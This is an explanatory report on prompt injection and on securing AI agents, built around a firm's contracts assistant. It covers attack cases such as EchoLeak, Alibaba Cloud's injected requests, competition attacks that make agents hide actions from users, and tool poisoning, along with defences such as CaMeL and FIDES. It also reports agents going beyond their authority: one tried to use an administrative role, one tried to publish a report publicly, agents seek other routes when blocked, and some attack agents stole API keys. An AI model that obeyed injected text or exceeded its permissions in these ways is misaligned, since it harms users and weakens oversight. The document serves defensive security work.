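Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that customers had nothing to install and that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. These changes restrict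 what reaches the model and how data can leave, but they don't stop the model from following an outsider's instruction.

Matsuoka notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The flaw's classification still reflects the older way of thinking. In the public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, Microsoft filed it under "Injection", a general class covering failures to neutralise "special elements" in text. A quotation mark can be a special element in a database command, but a polite request in an email contains nothing comparable for a program to neutralise.

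EchoLeak could expose data even though Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so removing that permission may not prevent a leak. Suppose the contracts assistant only saves drafts for an employee to approve. If the employee's mail program loads remote images when it displays a draft, data could leak before the employee reads it. The firm's data-flow map should therefore include anything its software loads automatically.

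Matsuoka also describes ShadowLeak, a flaw that affected ChatGPT's research agent when users connected it to Gmail. The agent made the harmful request from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's own network logs might have contained no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and it too has no known victims.

### Can a legitimate supplier commit prompt injection?

Prompt injection can also come from an organisation's own supplier. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider of rented computing, admitted sending instructions to its customers' AI agents.

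According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer found that ordinary queries made through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had begun to return errors. Some of the errors included a request in English, addressed to the agent running the tool, for the computer's login name, its public IP address and the location of the project's code. The request also covered the agent's task, operating instructions and available tools, but the developer supplied none of this information.

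Alibaba Cloud said that frequent calls by an AI agent had triggered a measure against suspected abuse, and that it wanted the details only to tell suspicious traffic from normal use. It promised to limit such measures to conclusive cases of malicious use and to stop delivering them as prompts. Its explanation doesn't fully account for the behaviour, because the developer could also get the text with a single request if it carried the tool's exact identifier. Another user couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

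Whether this was prompt injection depends on whether "untrusted source" includes a source that people trust for information but that has no authority to give instructions. The developer's checks indicated that the text came from the provider's own servers. Customers trust those servers to report which machines they are renting, but they haven't authorised the provider to direct their agents to collect information from their laptops.

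However, the definition can't cover every instruction in a tool's response. An error message such as "wait one minute and try again" is also an instruction from a supplier, and a useful agent should follow it. Following it helps with the user's task and discloses nothing the user would want to withhold. By contrast, Alibaba Cloud requested details that the developer's queries didn't require, and some of those details were confidential.

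A provider may question a client that behaves suspiciously, but the company could have blocked the request and asked the customer. Instead, it addressed the agent, trying to get the customer's software to answer without the customer's consent. This was an attempted prompt injection, whatever the motive, and it also fits the definition based on conflicting interests. There is no evidence that any agent complied.

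For an assessor, the route the company used matters more than its good intentions, because an intruder who took control of a supplier's service could send the same kind of text with the same valid certificate. The manufacturing firm should therefore treat responses from its suppliers' software as text from outsiders and include them in its tests.

### A public competition

The largest public test of indirect injection so far is the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. It offered $40,000 in prizes, and 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios involved agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

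An attempt generally counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final response concealed this from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These percentages make the models look safer than they are because they include every failed attempt, even those by beginners, while an attacker who wants one confidential price needs to succeed only once. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These figures exclude four trial scenarios.

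On the other hand, participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action to cause. A real supplier would have to guess much of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, since a more capable attacker could do better with the same information.

The researchers also took 2,679 successful attacks and reran them against every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. These results suggest that the weakness isn't due to one developer's mistake, and that changing suppliers may reduce the risk but won't remove it.

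### Google DeepMind's test

By autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the competition had almost stopped working on the best models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that less than 1% of these attacks succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They wanted to know whether this meant developers had solved prompt injection.

In each of 100 test scenarios, the attacker's goal was harmless and unrelated to the user's task. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the booking system's response contains an instruction for the agent to record a blood pressure reading in a health tracker. Harmless goals test whether a model ignores instructions from the wrong source, since a model might refuse a harmful instruction only because it is harmful.

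The attacker was a group of cooperating AI agents that revised their texts based on the target's responses. They could make up to 320 queries per scenario, and the target counted as resisting only if every attempt failed. For the Gemini models, the researchers switched off all defences outside the model. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker tested.

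| Target | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |

#### Why a model can pass one test and fail the other

Much of the contrast comes from what each test counts. The rate for carried-over attacks is the share of individual attacks that work, while the new test asks whether any of up to 320 works. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success would be

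1 − (1 − p)³²⁰.

Setting this to 34%, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 4 Argon failed, gives p ≈ 0.13%. A model could therefore resist 99.87% of attempts and still fail in about a third of the scenarios.

The attempts weren't really independent, because the attacking agents learned from earlier ones. The attack succeeded in 13 scenarios within the first 150 queries and in another 21 within the next 170, so it became somewhat more effective over time. Attacks written for older models and reused on newer ones can't improve in this way. Developers may also have trained newer models to resist them, since Dziemian and colleagues gave each company the attacks on its own models.

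The harmless goals probably matter too, because a model that has learned to recognise theft or sabotage has fewer signs of an attack to detect when the injected request looks like ordinary work. The researchers changed the goals, the attacker and the number of attempts all at once, so their results can't show how much each contributed. The harmless goals are still a reason to take the results seriously for the contracts assistant. It normally looks up prices and emails them to suppliers, so a hostile request to do so might not look harmful.

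The test was harsher than most real attacks in one respect, because a supplier who sent the firm 320 strange emails might attract attention and would see only the replies. But the supplier could rent the same model, practise on a rough copy of the assistant, and send the firm only the text that worked best. Dziemian and colleagues found that at least half of the successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model.

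The figures also describe models, not finished products, because the outside defences were off. In a smaller experiment on Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on, the attacking agents succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. These agents ran on a weaker model and had only 25 queries per scenario, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the defences helped.

### Can better training solve the problem?

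The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (July 2026) made the most optimistic claim. Anthropic had reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios tested. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

This is progress, but the 0% attack success rate depended on two safeguards outside the model, one that scanned incoming text for instructions and one that blocked dangerous actions. Without them, the rate was 3.7%. Even with them, 129 scenarios are too few to rule out occasional failures. If such attacks worked in 1% of scenarios, a test of that size would still have no successful attacks about 27% of the time.

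OpenAI has made the largest documented attempt to train models to resist prompt injection. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and a varied group of defending models against each other. They rewarded the attacker for each valid success and the defenders for resisting attacks and finishing the user's task. The attacker found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and OpenAI used the attacker to train GPT-5.6, its most resistant model at the time.

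Wallace and colleagues hope for a cycle in which each stronger defender helps to train a stronger attacker, which then helps to train a stronger defender, but they write that robustness "remains far from solved". The cycle will protect customers only if the defenders improve faster than attackers outside the company. Kurakin and colleagues found that more capable models are also better attackers.

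Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. This fits Wallace and colleagues' explanation that earlier training fell short because the examples were too few or too alike, so models learned to recognise those examples and remained vulnerable to other attacks.

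Others doubt that training can ever be enough. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports that OWASP researcher Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). In the same statement, quoted by ITPro, the company said it expected to keep reducing the risk through training and safeguards around the model.

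The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest, because "solving" prompt injection can mean two things. The stricter meaning is a guarantee like that of a parameterised query. No published result comes close to this, and David C's argument explains why more training may never provide it. The weaker meaning is making attacks rare enough for a particular use, and training has already helped a great deal with that. Whether it has helped enough depends on how much harm a single successful attack would do. An occasional failure might be tolerable in a tool that summarises public web pages, but not in one that can email confidential prices to competitors.

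The firm can't retrain its supplier's model to this standard, but it can choose a resistant model and write careful instructions. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of both in *INFUSE*, which tested 19 models on long tasks such as fixing software and deploying systems. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, from 3.2% for the most resistant model to 41.9% for the least. On a subset of cases in which attacks worked especially often, adding defensive instructions to the prompt cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though some models then did their legitimate work less well. Separate classifiers meant to catch unsafe text cut it only to about 44%. Even the 14.3% achieved with defensive instructions is far too high for an assistant that can send mail without an employee's approval.

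## Limiting what a misled AI tool can do

Since no model resists every injection, the manufacturing firm has to plan for its contracts assistant eventually following a supplier's hidden instruction. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's 2026 advice is to assume an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences. The organisation should therefore design the surrounding system to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they can hold even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

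### Excessive agency

OWASP gives three causes of excessive agency, or more power than a tool's task needs. The contracts assistant could suffer from all of them:

- Too many functions: the mail software might let the assistant forward and delete messages, although it only needs to reply.
- Too many permissions: its account can read every contract, although most replies need only the contract with the supplier who wrote.
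- Too much autonomy: it can send a reply that no employee has seen.

Excess permissions can do harm even without an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked the company's coding agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automated check stopped it.

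### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An outsider can steal data through a tool that has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send information out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in a series of posts that includes *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* describes a case on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An attacker posted an issue, normally a bug report or request, with hidden instructions. An agent that read the issue leaked data from private projects.

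Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but each removal makes the contracts assistant less useful.

| What the firm removes | Worst outcome that remains | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Private data: the assistant can read only the contract with the supplier who wrote | A supplier receives a wrong or overgenerous reply, but no competitor's prices | Answers that compare suppliers |
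| Untrusted content: the assistant answers employees' questions and never reads suppliers' emails | A hidden instruction in a stored contract misleads an employee | Automatic replies, which were the reason for building it |
| Way out: the assistant only saves drafts, and no program loads images or links from them | An employee sends a misleading draft | An employee's time for every reply |

Limiting the tool's access to private data disrupts this firm's work least, because an ordinary reply never needs a second supplier's contract. The limit works only if the software identifies the supplier from the sender's verified address and adds that name to every search. If the model chooses the name instead, a hidden instruction can change it.

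The model may also have memorised prices from the old correspondence used for fine-tuning, and restricting access to the contract store would not stop it from revealing them. The firm would have to remove other suppliers' prices from the training set or use the AI supplier's original model.

The trifecta covers only data theft. A criminal who gets the assistant to confirm new bank details needs no confidential information, so the firm also has to limit what the assistant can agree to.

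### Safeguards and how to check them

Each safeguard needs a check that doesn't rely on the model behaving well. Suppose a tester asks the assistant for another supplier's contract and the model refuses. The assistant's account might still have permission to read that contract, and a better-worded request might succeed. The tester should therefore also use that account to request the contract directly, without going through the model.

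| Safeguard | On the contracts assistant | How an assessor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | It can reply to the sender and search one supplier's contracts | List the account's actual permissions, then use the account to try forbidden actions |
| Separate identity | It has its own account, which no employee shares | Confirm that the log distinguishes its actions from employees' actions |
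| Sandbox | It opens attachments in an isolated environment | From inside, try to reach the firm's other files and systems |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | It can connect only to the AI supplier, the contract store and the mail server | Try to connect to an address that is not on the list |
| Human approval | An employee approves consequential replies | Try to send one without approval; mix faulty drafts with ordinary ones and count how many employees stop |
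| Logging | The log records each email, search, draft, approver and recipient | Reconstruct one reply from the log alone; confirm that the assistant's account can't edit the log |
| Means to stop | One switch disables the account and cancels queued mail | Use it in the middle of a task and see what still goes out |

An agent that works under an employee's account can do everything that employee can. A separate identity lets the firm give the agent narrower access and cut it off without locking anyone out.

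A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and networks a tool can reach. Nguyen and colleagues tested prompt injection on agents running in sandboxes with read-only system files, restricted outgoing traffic and limited computing power. Such restrictions are harder to maintain in daily work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that every new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. An email assistant needs network access, so its sandbox must have openings, and the assessor should examine each one.

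Limits on outgoing traffic also help when an agent tries to send data somewhere unsafe on its own initiative. In another incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automated check blocked this too. A list of approved addresses would also have blocked it, provided the site wasn't on the list.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another route when denied permission, so blocking one action may not be enough. Anthropic therefore has its coding agent stop and hand over to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. The firm could set a similar limit for the assistant. The assistant's manual switch should withdraw the account's access, because an instruction to stop is only more text, which the model may ignore.

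### Do people read what they approve?

The main objection to human approval is approval fatigue: people who approve actions all day stop examining them.

Anthropic reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

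Anthropic sells the agent and published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also had no files of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than employees would be. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but participants who had to approve each action still allowed 40% of those that exceeded the agent's task. Letting people write rules in advance didn't help, and in the study's initial sample of 94 people, such rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval.

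Even at the better rate, approval gives weak protection against a persistent attacker. Suppose employees stop 60% of malicious drafts, and a supplier's emails produce five of them. If each draft has an independent chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%.

The chance is much lower if the first employee to notice a malicious draft reports it and the firm blocks the supplier. Employees therefore need an easy way to report a draft as well as a button to reject it.

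Approval can work better than these figures suggest if the firm asks users for it less often and gives them more information when it does. Users of Anthropic's agent reject only 3% of requests to run individual commands but 39% of the plans it submits for approval. Plans may contain more to object to, but people probably also pay more attention to an occasional decision that they understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

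*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an action may also lie outside the action. For example, an employee who sees a price of €4.10 per unit in a draft can't tell whose price it is. The approval screen should show the recipient's name next to the contract each price came from, and warn the employee if they don't match. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether an action can be undone. An email to an outsider usually can't be.

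The firm can require a person to approve replies that contain prices, payment terms or bank details, and let the assistant answer questions about delivery dates without approval. Some commercial platforms already offer more than one level of review. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's agent service can either ask a person to confirm an action or hand it over for the person to change.

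Another option is an automated reviewer, which isn't affected by fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so text hidden in them can't reach it directly. But in an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic says it should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

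### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL prevents an outsider's text from determining an agent's actions. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a two-model design that Willison published in 2023. One model plans the task and never reads untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text and has no tools.

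Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts work together. On the contracts assistant, they would work like this:

1. The firm gives the planning model a trusted instruction, such as "answer the supplier's question from that supplier's contract".
2. The planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python, before any model has read the email. The program fetches the email, finds the contract, drafts a reply and sends it.
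3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Where a step requires understanding the email, it passes the text to the second, quarantined model, which can only return a value such as a topic or a draft.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The draft inherits tags from both the email and the contract.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a small function that checks the call and its tags and then allows or denies it.

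Suppose the supplier's attachment contains a hidden request for competitors' prices. The planning model never receives the request, and the program has no step that fetches other contracts. The request can mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't search the store or send mail.

The separation isn't enough by itself. If the program takes the reply address from the text of the email, a hidden instruction could make the quarantined model return a different address. Every step would run as planned, but the reply would go to the attacker. Willison credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding this flaw in the original two-model idea. The tags help because they record that the address came from an outsider's text, so a policy can block the email or check with an employee.

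#### What CaMeL achieves and costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking section of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The section has 16 tasks, such as paying a bill, and nine attacks on each. They used two models and ran the tests with the security policies off and on. The attack figures include only the runs that finished.

| | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
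|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without attacks, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Tasks completed without attacks, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Successful attacks, policies off | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| Successful attacks, policies on | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |

The policies stopped every attack but cut completed tasks by almost half. Most of the measured protection came from separating the two models, since only five of 622 attacks succeeded without any policies. In about two thirds of the task-attack combinations, the plan for the user's task would never include the action the attacker needed. The benchmark's attacks are also fixed texts, so the results may understate how much the policies help against an attacker who adapts. Because there were only 16 tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by more than 20 percentage points in either direction.

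Garby and colleagues ran this comparison to evaluate their own design, which completed 65% to 75% of the tasks with its protections on, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded against it. However, a wider comparison had similar results for CaMeL. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with attacks that adapted to each defence. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced completed tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models.

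CaMeL has other drawbacks. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than defences based on prompts or filters. Programmers must also document the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes its program before seeing any output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers this a modest, one-time job. Writing and updating the security policies is a lasting burden. If the policies often require employees to approve exceptions, approval fatigue returns.

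#### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL protects the choice of actions better than it protects their content. For example, a hidden instruction can still make the quarantined model misstate a delivery date in a reply that goes to the right supplier.

It also can't help when the user asks the AI to follow instructions in an outsider's document. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' own design involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers consider such cases outside its scope. More generally, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that separating planning from reading doesn't work for tasks whose steps are set out in untrusted data. The firm would therefore have to list the kinds of request the assistant may handle, rather than tell it to "do what the supplier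 asks".

CaMeL's policies check one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that these policies can't easily express a rule about a whole task, such as "close every incident ticket that you open". Their extension checks the complete plan against such rules before the agent acts.

The protection also depends on correct software. Garby and colleagues found flaws in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks tags, and CaMeL has no mathematical proof that the tracking is sound. They have proved that their own interpreter's tracking is sound, but that interpreter still relies on the firm to label its data correctly and put checks on every sensitive action.

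### Information-flow control

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older security technique in which software labels data and checks the labels before the data moves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built at Microsoft around this technique. In FIDES, each piece of data has one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it.

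When the agent combines data, the result may be read only by people who could read all of it. If R₁ and R₂ are the sets of permitted readers of two documents, the permitted readers of a text based on both are R₁ ∩ R₂, the people in both sets. For the contracts assistant,

{firm, supplier A} ∩ {firm, supplier B} = {firm}.

A draft based on both suppliers' contracts can therefore go to neither of them, however the model words it.

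FIDES enforces two main rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence the decision, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES doesn't require the agent to write the whole plan in advance. It hides untrusted text from the planning model, but a quarantined model can read the text and answer a question about it from a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email requests a meeting. The planning model can then use the answer, because a "yes" has almost no room for a hidden instruction.

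On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. FIDES completed 41% to 59% of tasks, depending on which of the benchmark's four sections they came from, compared with 70% to 99% for the ordinary agent. Replacing GPT-4o with o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's completion rate in the travel section from 41% to 68%. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may do better still.

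FIDES labels data but doesn't track everything the data influences, so an outsider who can see which actions the agent takes may be able to infer a little about the confidential information behind them. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would prevent too many useful actions.

### Filters that look for attacks

A filter is meant to detect malicious text before the model reads it. It is easier to install than CaMeL or FIDES, but it has to recognise each new attack, whereas those designs restrict actions whatever the text contains. PIGuard, one of the filters that Ma and colleagues tested, stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose only to 4.6%, so the result depends heavily on the model the filter protects.

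Filters can also remove harmless text that an agent needs. For this reason, PIGuard and another filter reduced the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. Filters protected least when the user let outside text decide what the agent should do. On such tasks, between 46% and 54% of adapted attacks got past three filters on GPT-4o-mini, because a malicious request can look like ordinary content. Three designs that restrict what the agent can do kept the rate of successful attacks at or below 11% on every type of task. Members of Ma's team had helped develop two of these designs, and a separate team developed the third.

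The contracts assistant is like those vulnerable tasks because each supplier's email determines what it should do. A filter could stop some crude attacks, but the firm shouldn't rely on it to protect competitors' prices.

The firm may not need CaMeL's software either, because the assistant has a narrow job. Programmers can write the plan once: identify the sender, search only that supplier's contracts, draft a reply and address it to the sender. The model would interpret the question and write the draft, but it would never choose a contract or a recipient. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers who recommend this kind of trade-off, making an agent safer by preventing it from attempting arbitrary tasks. An employee at the firm would have to handle any request that the plan doesn't cover.

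## Suppliers, surrounding software and confidential data

Narrow permissions, fixed plans and approval screens all rely on ordinary software, and an attacker who breaks that software does not need to mislead the model. Testers could send the contracts assistant thousands of hostile emails without discovering that its database accepts commands from unauthenticated users, or that a company unknown to them keeps a copy of every prompt.

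### McKinsey's Lilli

Employees of the consulting firm McKinsey use its internal AI platform, Lilli, to search the firm's research, analyse documents and discuss client work. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the security start-up's AI agent attacked Lilli on 28 February 2026. The agent started with only a domain name and, by CodeWall's account, had read and write access to the whole production database within two hours.

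The agent found the documentation for Lilli's API on the public internet. It listed more than 200 endpoints (addresses where software accepts requests), and 22 of them required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches to the database. McKinsey's programmers had parameterised the values in each request, which is the standard defence against SQL injection. But their software copied the names of the data fields straight into the database command, so anyone who could choose a field name could change the command.

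CodeWall says this exposed 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, so an attacker could have rewritten them without changing any code. Editing the system prompts would be more powerful than prompt injection, because the attacker wouldn't have to get past the instruction hierarchy.

McKinsey fixed the flaws within a day of hearing about them, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*. The company told The Register that an outside forensic firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data.

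CodeWall sells automated attack testing, and its article ends with an invitation to potential customers. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, the security analyst Edward Kiledjian (2026) considers the flaw credible but thinks the company overstated what it had shown. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and it did not clearly distinguish between data the agent could reach, data it read and data it copied. The figure of 46.5 million messages might come from counting database rows without reading them. Kiledjian also doubts that McKinsey's public policy for reporting flaws authorised anyone to explore a live database.

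The two companies' accounts are compatible because CodeWall reports retrieving employee identifiers and search histories, while McKinsey's statement covers only client information. How reassuring that statement is depends on how far back McKinsey's logs go and whether they record what someone read.

In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo classifies the case as an application security failure that happened to reach an AI system, which is right on the public evidence. A test of Lilli's model would have missed the flaw, and CodeWall says McKinsey's own scanners did miss it. But the writable prompts made the failure more serious, because an attacker could have silently changed how Lilli answered every employee, as Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, pointed out.

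The contracts assistant's software needs to read its system prompt but never needs to change it. The firm should therefore store the prompt where the running software has no write access, and compare its hash with that of the approved version each time the software starts. CodeWall claims that a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs, while Kiledjian replies that this depends on how the organisation has set up its logging. The firm can test its own setup by having an administrator change one word of the prompt and seeing whether anyone notices.

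### Components to check

The firm's existing security team can do much of this work. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* concludes that access controls, monitoring and encryption can reduce many of the risks to AI data, with poisoning and backdoors as the main exceptions. But the team needs to know which components exist, and recording them is one purpose of the inventory.

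| Component | Failure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Code inside the file runs when software loads it | Accept only formats that hold no code; compare every file's hash with the developer's; load it first in a sandbox |
| Library | A release contains a known flaw or malicious code | Fix the exact version; search vulnerability databases; delay new releases |
| Connector or tool server | It copies data elsewhere or gives the model hostile instructions | Read its code and tool descriptions; compare what it sends with what the assistant requested |
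| Gateway or application builder | A default password or exposed file reveals the firm's API keys | Try to reach it from outside the firm; replace default passwords; limit what each key can spend |
| Add-on | It records conversations or forwards them to other companies | Read its data terms; change the settings; send a traceable test message |

The AI supplier loads the contracts assistant's main model, so the firm has to ask the supplier about that file. However, the firm may have downloaded a small embedding model to search the contract store. Many models come in Python's pickle format, which can run code when loaded. NVIDIA describes formats such as safetensors as more secure, but they don't protect the tokenizer, which converts text to tokens and back. ControlPlane warns that tampering with the tokenizer works across safetensors and two other common formats, and survives fine-tuning.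 The firm should check the hash of every file in the download, including the tokenizer files.

Waiting a short time before installing a new library release is an easy precaution, because other users often discover a malicious release soon after publication. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a tool that stops programmers from installing new packages for a set period. The firm needs a way to skip the delay for urgent security fixes.

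#### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector links an AI tool to another service, such as a mailbox. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. An MCP server gives the model a list of functions with a description of each, and runs the ones the model calls. The model reads these descriptions as part of its input, so whoever writes them can hide instructions there, an attack known as tool poisoning. Help Net Security reports that researchers have also found MCP software with flaws that let attackers run their own code.

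In 2025, someone published a fake email connector on npm, a public library of software packages. It sent messages as expected but secretly copied each one to the attacker. Had the manufacturing firm installed it, the attacker would have received every price the assistant quoted, even though the model had worked correctly and its tool calls named the right recipients. To catch this, a tester should send a message through the connector and check the mail server's record of who received it, including blind copies. A clean result applies only to the version tested, so the firm should switch off automatic updates.

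#### Gateways and add-ons

A gateway stores an organisation's keys for several AI suppliers and passes requests to them, which makes it a valuable target. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that attackers began using AI agents on 3 October 2026 to search for exposed gateways and application builders. The agents stole the keys they found, checked that the keys worked, and used them to pay for more attacks. Amazon discovered the campaign when the agents sent records of their own work to its decoy servers. Amazon couldn't verify every outcome in those records, so some of the listed targets may not have been compromised. According to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*, the weaknesses exploited included default administrator passwords, unfinished installations and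 known software flaws. An ordinary security check would have found most of these.

Add-ons can expose data without any attack. According to Slack's *Router* entry, Ramp's Router, an add-on for the workplace chat service Slack, records what users send to models and what comes back, and keeps it for a year unless someone turns recording off. Turning it off doesn't delete existing records, so an administrator has to remove those separately.

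### What suppliers store, read and train on

A supplier can promise not to train on a customer's text and still keep it for months, but customers often treat storage, access and training as a single privacy question. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) gives an example from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies that run models. Customers who use OpenRouter's setting to exclude companies that train on prompts need another setting to exclude companies that store them.

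Some suppliers keep text for security reasons. Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs* reports that Anthropic planned to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI said it could detect suspicious patterns without keeping customers' prompts. A short retention period protects the firm's prices, but it may also leave less evidence if someone misuses its account.

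The law can override a supplier's promise to delete data. *For Survivors Using Chatbots, 'Delete' Doesn't Always Mean Deleted* (Torek, 2025) describes a US court order in a copyright case that made OpenAI preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The firm should therefore ask what exceptions apply to a supplier's retention period, as well as how long it is.

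Training is the hardest of the three to undo. The supplier can delete a stored prompt, but a model trained on that prompt may have memorised a price from it.

### The Dragos study

A customer can't normally see what happens to a prompt after sending it. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, presents a study by the security company Dragos that made some of this visible. Between July and November 2026, the researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. The method had three parts:

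1. They placed unique secrets in each prompt, such as a web address that existed nowhere else and working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, each secret went to one provider in one request.
2. They watched for anyone who opened an address or used a key. The secret identified the prompt it came from.
3. They sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers, to find out which route leaked.

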